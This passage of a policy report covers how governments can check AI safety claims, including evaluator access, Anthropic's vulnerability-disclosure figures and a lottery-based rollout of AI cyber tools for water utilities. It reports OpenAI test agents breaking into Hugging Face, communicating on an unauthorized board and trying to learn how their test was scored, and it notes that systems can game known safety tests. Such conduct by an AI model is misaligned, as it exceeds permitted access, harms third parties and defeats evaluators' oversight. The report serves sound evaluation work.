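A tester whom the company neither chose nor paid still needs access to more than its public products. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Nobody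 could have learned this by trying OpenAI's public products.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts appear in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

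Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. If OpenAI is right, a company needs clear rules about what its staff may pass to evaluators, and if the researchers are right, employees elsewhere will be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Either way, an evaluator's access should not depend on what individual employees think they may share. A written agreement could list the records, models and staff that the evaluator may see and specify who settles disputes. Casper and colleagues also want laws that protect employees who report violations.

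The European Union has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

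It is not yet clear how far the powers reach. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests companies run before release, which would include the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

Government institutes without regulatory powers depend on the companies' cooperation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no such powers. Critics worried that their close ties to industry, although useful, might affect their impartiality. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has some reason to judge the current one leniently. The British institute's report on OpenAI shows no sign of this, but its finding agreed with the company's own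 rating, so it tests the institute's independence less well than a disagreement would.

### Too few staff, and too much waiting

The bodies that are supposed to do this checking may not have enough staff or money. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. In 2024 the American AI institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million. The Pentagon found it unrealistic for every office to check its own suppliers, so it set up a specialist center.

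More staff would help, and so would checking fewer things. The Pentagon first planned to audit 221,286 suppliers, then limited the audits to 78,085 that handle sensitive information. Schoemaker cites estimates of $14,300 a year for a company to assess itself and $37,000 for an outside audit and certificate. Across 78,085 companies, the extra $22,700 each comes to almost $1.8 billion a year, so nobody should demand audits of everything. But an agency about to spend $3 million a year on an AI tool that reads medical records can afford $37,000 to have it tested. Britain had committed about £100 million to its institute and hired dozens of researchers by 2024, which suggests the staff shortage is partly a matter of choice.

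Officials who keep asking for evidence, however, may never act. Casper and colleagues recall that tobacco companies and opponents of climate action called for more research for decades, and they see some of the same language in debates about AI. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may build from rules about how they work, such as registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone limits on what developers may build, but it is a reason to adopt rules about how they work sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments, although China, the EU and South Korea partly did.

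They reply to the complaint about cost by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take the most burdensome of these measures. That is true, but a rule that adds no costs for the largest companies could still be expensive for a smaller rival, as Stigler would have warned. Applying the rules only above a certain size or cost, as many proposals do, would reduce the problem.

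When deciding on purchases, officials should mainly consider whether a step is cheap and reversible or expensive and lasting. A water utility should disconnect its controllers from the internet now, without waiting for a study, since it can quickly reconnect them. It should not sign a five-year contract for defensive AI based on the August 2026 letter. If a decision needs a test first, the official should set a deadline for the results and say what the agency will do in the meantime. Otherwise, a company that benefits from delay can keep asking for more studies.

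### Questions for an official

1. Who outside the company has seen the full evidence? Cryptographers had Anthropic's lattice results for two weeks and could say how far they were from a real attack.
2. What did the company try that did not work? CIRG asked AI companies to publish this, and few sales presentations will include it.
3. Did the test resemble our situation? The British institute's network had no defenders.
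4. Would someone with nothing to sell recommend the same remedy, at the same speed? The NSA and the NCSC gave different dates for the same switch.
5. Who picked the tester, who paid, and who will repeat part of the work? Changing all three in Gujarat cut false passes by 80 percent.
6. Can we still say no when the results arrive? FedRAMP felt that it could not.
7. If the adviser has declared an interest, whom else have we asked? Advisers in the coin experiment exaggerated more after disclosure.
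8. How much of the evidence is the company's own? A few organizations supplied most of the self-citations in comments on AI rules.
9. What may the evaluator see, and who can end that access? The dispute over the three OpenAI researchers turns partly on this.
10. What can we do now that is cheap and easy to undo?

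## Measuring whether AI safety spending works

Money for AI safety mostly pays for defensive cyber tools, monitoring of AI systems, evaluations of AI models, and safety research. Officials who fund this work need to know how much harm it prevents, which is much easier to measure for some purchases than for others.

| What the money buys | Harm it should reduce | What officials can count |
|---|---|---|
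| Defensive cyber tools | Break-ins and the cost of recovering from them | Break-ins, lost service and repair bills, given enough sites |
| Monitoring of AI systems | Misuse by customers, unauthorized actions by AI agents | Only the cases that somebody notices |
| Evaluations of AI models | Harm from releasing or buying a dangerous model | Whether a result changed a decision, but seldom the harm avoided |
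| Safety research | Failures of future systems | Almost nothing directly |

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search for flaws in open-source software, so outsiders can check some of its results. Its Claude models scan the code, outside security firms review some of what they find, and the company reports flaws to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

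| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received reports of, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, found only 217 entries marked "fixed". That was 15 more than in early September, while the number of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers had another 4,866 flaws that were not yet fixed (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

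The two counts of fixes differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw maintainers have released a patch for, even if they never answered the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German website about AI, points out that VulnCheck used the smaller number and so got a lower fix rate. The larger number is probably more accurate, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4 and 12 percent of the flaws they had received.

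VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, a rate of 0.6 percent. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. A better measure is the share of flaws that maintainers fix within a set time after the report. The public figures allow only a rough upper limit on that share, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws as of May 22 and that maintainers had patched 97 of them. Even if all 629 patches released by November were for that batch, about 60 percent of it would still have had no known patch after more than five months.

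In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: many reports were still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publishing a flaw, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had so much work that some had asked the company to slow down. By November the 90-day window had ended for the oldest reports but not for many newer ones, since the ledger had grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in eight weeks. In October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity", according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's analysis when his article appeared.

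Flaws in open-source software are hard to fix because the work depends on volunteers. Anthropic reported that business customers used its code scanner to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and explained that those companies were repairing their own code. The figure comes from the seller, but it fits the view that labor limits repairs. Some money has begun to go toward that labor. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies to help maintainers sort and fix reports, according to the Atlantic Council. In August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund that pays for patching and for designs that prevent whole classes of attack, TNW (2026) reported. Funders could judge both programs by comparing how many flaws get fixed in funded projects and in similar projects without a grant.

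Anthropic also publishes a "true positive" rate of 94.2 percent, which covers only the sixth of the findings that outside firms reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix as true positives. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic and confirmed six as minor, with nine still undecided. VulnCheck thinks these results cast doubt on the 94.2 percent, but it links the curl reports to Anthropic's newer scanner, which can send findings to maintainers without outside review. The curl results therefore don't test the accuracy of the reviewed findings, though they do show that maintainers have to check unreviewed reports themselves.

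A patch is evidence that the program works only if the program caused it. In June, VulnCheck found patches in the ledger that maintainers had released before Anthropic reported the flaw. Anthropic now counts a patch only if it comes after the report. This removes the clearest errors, but some maintainers may still have been working from someone else's report of the same flaw.

### How many of the flaws attackers use

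Patching a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would have used it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's study of the first half of the year, added 495 flaws to the list of those attackers were known to have exploited, equal to 1.4 percent of the flaws published in that period. The share was still about 1.4 percent in November, when the year's total of published flaws passed 100,000, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). If the same share applied to Anthropic's findings, the 629 patches would include about nine flaws that attackers would have used. The real number could be higher, because Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws.

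The percentage is a poor measure of progress, though. Newly exploited flaws rose 10 percent over the previous six months, but published flaws rose 45 percent, so the percentage fell even though attackers were exploiting more flaws. AI scanners can also lower the percentage by finding flaws that no attacker would bother with. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

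Attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, and VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the company overstated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders patched the flaws in time, just as the small number of computer failures in January 2000 could mean that the Y2K repairs had worked. Evidence of an attack also takes time to appear, with a median of 80 days after publication for exploited flaws. Attackers had used 1.3 percent of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for all flaws.

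VulnCheck sells data that helps customers choose which few flaws to fix, so a finding that few flaws matter suits its business, and Garrity's study ends with a sales pitch. KIberblick, which corrected some of VulnCheck's interpretation, has its own flaw-finding service and advertises that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the flaws it reported. The ledger is public, so readers can count the entries themselves rather than trust any of these companies. But Anthropic and VulnCheck count only fixes and known attacks, and neither estimates how many attacks the fixes prevented.

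### A rollout by lottery

Estimating that requires a comparison group. A lottery like the one that could have tested endpoint software would create one, and governments had a chance to run such a lottery among water utilities in 2026. In August, the Trump administration began Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that offers Texas water utilities free cyber and AI tools from 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Palo Alto Networks. The White House wants to use lessons from the pilot to decide whether to expand it to other states. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) mentions no comparison group, though the organizers may have planned one.

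Comparing utilities that seek help with those that don't would mismeasure the effect of the help. More than 100 water systems contacted a free help center in its first few months (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Some of these systems probably have unusually careful managers, which would make the help look better than it is. Others may have called because they had just been attacked, which would make it look worse.

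Suppose a government funds AI defense tools for 2,400 small utilities. It can't install them everywhere at once, so it draws lots to divide the utilities into three waves of 800.

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | From month 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | AI tools | AI tools | AI tools |
| Wave 2 | Waiting | AI tools | AI tools |
| Wave 3 | Waiting | Waiting | AI tools |

Every utility gets free advice on the first day, such as how to disconnect its controllers from the internet, so the study measures what the tools add to those precautions. Analysts compare utilities that have the tools with those still waiting for them in the same half-year, because attacks may surge at any time. If foreign hackers began a campaign in month 8, comparing each utility with its own past could make the tools look ineffective.

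The main outcome is the number of confirmed break-ins per utility per year. After each half-year, independent investigators search a random sample of utilities in every wave for traces of intruders, to keep detection equal between the groups. The study also records hours of lost service, repair bills and insurance claims. A claim is good evidence of a real loss, but *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* notes that insurers settle some incidents without a claim.

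A state auditor or a university with no ties to the sellers holds the data. The sellers and the office that runs the program see no results until the analysts have finished, because either might be tempted to change the program or its definitions.

The number of utilities needed depends mostly on how common break-ins are. If 6 percent of utilities without the tools have one each year (an invented figure) and the tools halve that rate, a simple one-year comparison needs about 1,500 utilities for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The waves raise this number a little because the groups with and without tools differ in size in each half-year. If a tenth of the utilities never install the tools, the study needs about 2,150, and 2,400 leaves some margin. On these assumptions, a study of 2,400 would find about 72 break-ins among utilities still waiting and 40 among those whose turn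 had come.

The same simple comparison needs many more sites when break-ins are rarer:

| Yearly chance of a break-in without the tools | With the tools | Utilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | 700 |
| 6% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 2% | 1% | 4,600 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 47,000 |

Nobody knows what share of water utilities are breached each year. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) mentions breaches of more than 100 American water utilities. The country has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so if 100 were breached in a year, the rate would be 0.2 percent, and the study would need to include nearly all of the systems. The real rate is probably higher, because some utilities don't notice breaches.

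Smaller programs cannot rely on counting break-ins, but some could choose recipients by lottery and have a red team attack both the utilities that got help and those that didn't, which takes far fewer sites. The initiative Greig describes could be tested this way, since it offers up to 500 utilities free help, including tools from Dragos, one of its funders. The EPA once announced $11.75 million in grants for ten projects to protect water systems from cyberattacks and extreme weather, but ten sites would be too few even for a red-team test.

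### When to stop

The organizers have to decide before the first installation what would make them stop or speed up. A reasonable set of rules for this program would be:

1. Analysts look at the results twice, at month 6 and month 12.
2. At month 6, everyone gets the tools immediately if the benefit is so large that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 tries.
3. If the tools interrupt water treatment at two utilities, all installations pause until an independent engineer finds the cause.
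4. After month 12, funding continues only if the estimated savings exceed the cost.

Fixing how many times analysts check the results matters because chance sometimes produces encouraging ones. If analysts checked every month and stopped at the first result that passed the usual one-in-twenty significance test, tools that did nothing would pass about one time in five.

Attackers could also distort the comparison by moving on to easier targets. Suppose each group would normally suffer 60 break-ins, but the tools shift 20 of them from the protected utilities to the waiting ones. The study would record 40 break-ins with the tools and 80 without, so the tools would appear to halve the risk even though the total is still 120. To check for this, the organizers could draw lots by region, so that the utilities near a protected one are usually protected too, and see whether the total falls.

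### What the tools must prevent to pay for themselves

The program's break-even point depends on its cost, the loss from each break-in and how much the tools reduce the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tools cost $12,000 a year per utility, including staff time, and that an average break-in costs $500,000. The program then costs $28.8 million a year. Without it, 6 percent of the 2,400 utilities, or 144, would suffer break-ins costing $72 million in total. The tools must prevent 40 percent of that loss for the program to break even.

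| Assumed risk reduction | Break-ins prevented | Savings | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | $7.2 million | $21.6 million lost |
| 25% | 36 | $18 million | $10.8 million lost |
| 50% | 72 | $36 million | $7.2 million gained |
| 75% | 108 | $54 million | $25.2 million gained |

A seller who advertises a 75 percent reduction in break-ins and a skeptic who expects 10 percent would reach opposite conclusions about whether the tools are worth buying at the same prices. Even a large study might not settle the matter. If it recorded 72 break-ins without the tools and 40 with them, the best estimate would be a 44 percent reduction, but the true figure could easily be from about 20 to 60 percent. The tools would almost certainly reduce break-ins, but the program might lose $14.4 million a year or gain as much.

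The government could extend the comparison, which would delay protection for the last wave, or it could use the result to bargain. At $6,000 a year per utility, the tools would pay for themselves even if they cut the risk by only 20 percent.

A rare disaster could also change the answer. If one break-in in 1,000 let an attacker poison a town's water and cause $500 million in losses, the average loss per break-in would double to $1 million, and the tools would break even at a 20 percent reduction. But a study that recorded 112 break-ins would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a disaster, so the disaster rate, the assumption that matters most, would still be a guess.

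### Harms too rare to count

Much AI safety work aims to prevent harms that have never happened, so the absence of those harms is weak evidence that the work succeeds. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If every launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen 39 percent of the time. For such harms, officials have to rely on indirect measures, each of which can mislead in a different way.

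**Tests on tasks the developer has not seen.** Testers can try to get an AI system to do something dangerous, such as helping to plan an attack on a water plant, and record how often it refuses. The results lose value once the developer knows the tasks, because the system may learn to handle those tasks and little else. Suppose testers publish 100 of their tasks and keep another 100 secret:

| | Refusals before safety training | Refusals after |
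|---|---|---|
| Published tasks | 55 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Secret tasks | 55 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The published score rose by 40 points, but results on the secret tasks suggest a real improvement of about 5. Testers need new secret tasks for each round because a developer that runs them on its own computers may see them. The system can also look for the answers itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to find out how their test was scored.

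Safety scores can also rise without any safety work. Casper and colleagues cite research that found many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability. An office that funds safety training should therefore compare models of similar ability that did and did not receive the training.

**Attacks on the safeguard.** If a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Testers should change their methods as they learn how the safeguard works, and report how much time and money it took to break it. Otherwise a high score may only mean that they gave up early.

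Paper exercises are worse because they leave out attackers' choices. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study that tested a British government security standard on four imaginary companies, using 200 randomly chosen flaws. The standard at least partly dealt with 98.5 percent of the flaws that affected the companies. But the researchers assumed the companies would install patches promptly, and real attackers do not choose flaws at random.

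**Near-miss reports.** A near miss is a failure caught before it does harm, such as when a permission check stops an AI agent from deleting a hospital's records. The number of reports depends on how willing staff are to report. An evaluator can correct for this by searching a random sample of activity logs, though only for failures that leave a record. If staff reported 5 of the 20 near misses in the sample, they are probably reporting a quarter of them, and 40 reports in a year would suggest about 160 near misses. If staff send 60 reports the next year but a new sample shows that they report three-quarters, the true number has fallen to about 80.

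**Incident databases.** Public lists of AI incidents cover many companies, but they contain mainly what companies disclose or journalists discover. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems without publishing a report on the causes, according to Casper and colleagues. Databases also capture obvious harms better than subtle ones. For example, developers can train a model to stop insulting an ethnic group while subtler prejudice remains in how it describes people. Fewer incidents would then be recorded, even though much of the harm remained. The number of incidents could also rise just because more people were using AI, so analysts should divide it by some measure of use.

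Officials can also count how often an evaluation of an AI model changes a decision. Suppose testing shows that one product in 20 leaks medical records, and rejecting it saves $2 million. Each test is then worth $100,000 on average, but only if the agency would reject a product that leaks.

### Contract terms that allow measurement

An agency can do little of this unless its contract with the seller allows it, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

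The contract should give the evaluator the tool's alerts, its activity logs and a record of every change to the model or its settings. AI companies update their products often. If the seller replaces the model in month 7, the water study will cover two products, and the evaluator will need the date of the change to separate their results. The agency should also keep the data when the contract ends so it can compare the next seller's tool with this one.

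Anthropic's total of software flaws reported to maintainers was lower in November than in October because the company had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. The correction was sensible, and Anthropic disclosed it, but it makes the two months hard to compare. A contract can require sellers to recalculate earlier figures whenever they change how they count.

The dispute between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs shows why evaluators should be able to publish without the seller's approval. A fair clause might give the seller 30 days to point out factual errors and let the evaluator withhold details of an unfixed flaw for 90 days, the period the software industry uses. The seller's objections could appear beside the results. The clause should cover disappointing results, since a seller will usually publish the good ones anyway.

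Evaluators could borrow a technique from Anthropic's ledger. For each finding, the company writes the details in a file and publishes only the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details have not changed. An agency could do the same with its secret test tasks and pass mark. The seller would learn nothing useful in advance, and the agency could not quietly lower the mark after seeing the results.

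Finally, the contract should expire soon after the results arrive. In the water program, the comparison ends at month 12 and the analysis might take two months. A contract that ends at month 18 would leave four months to renew, renegotiate or invite other bids. The contract should also state the renewal price, to limit the cost of lock-in. If the results are late, it could allow one short extension at the same price, so that the seller gains nothing by delaying the study.
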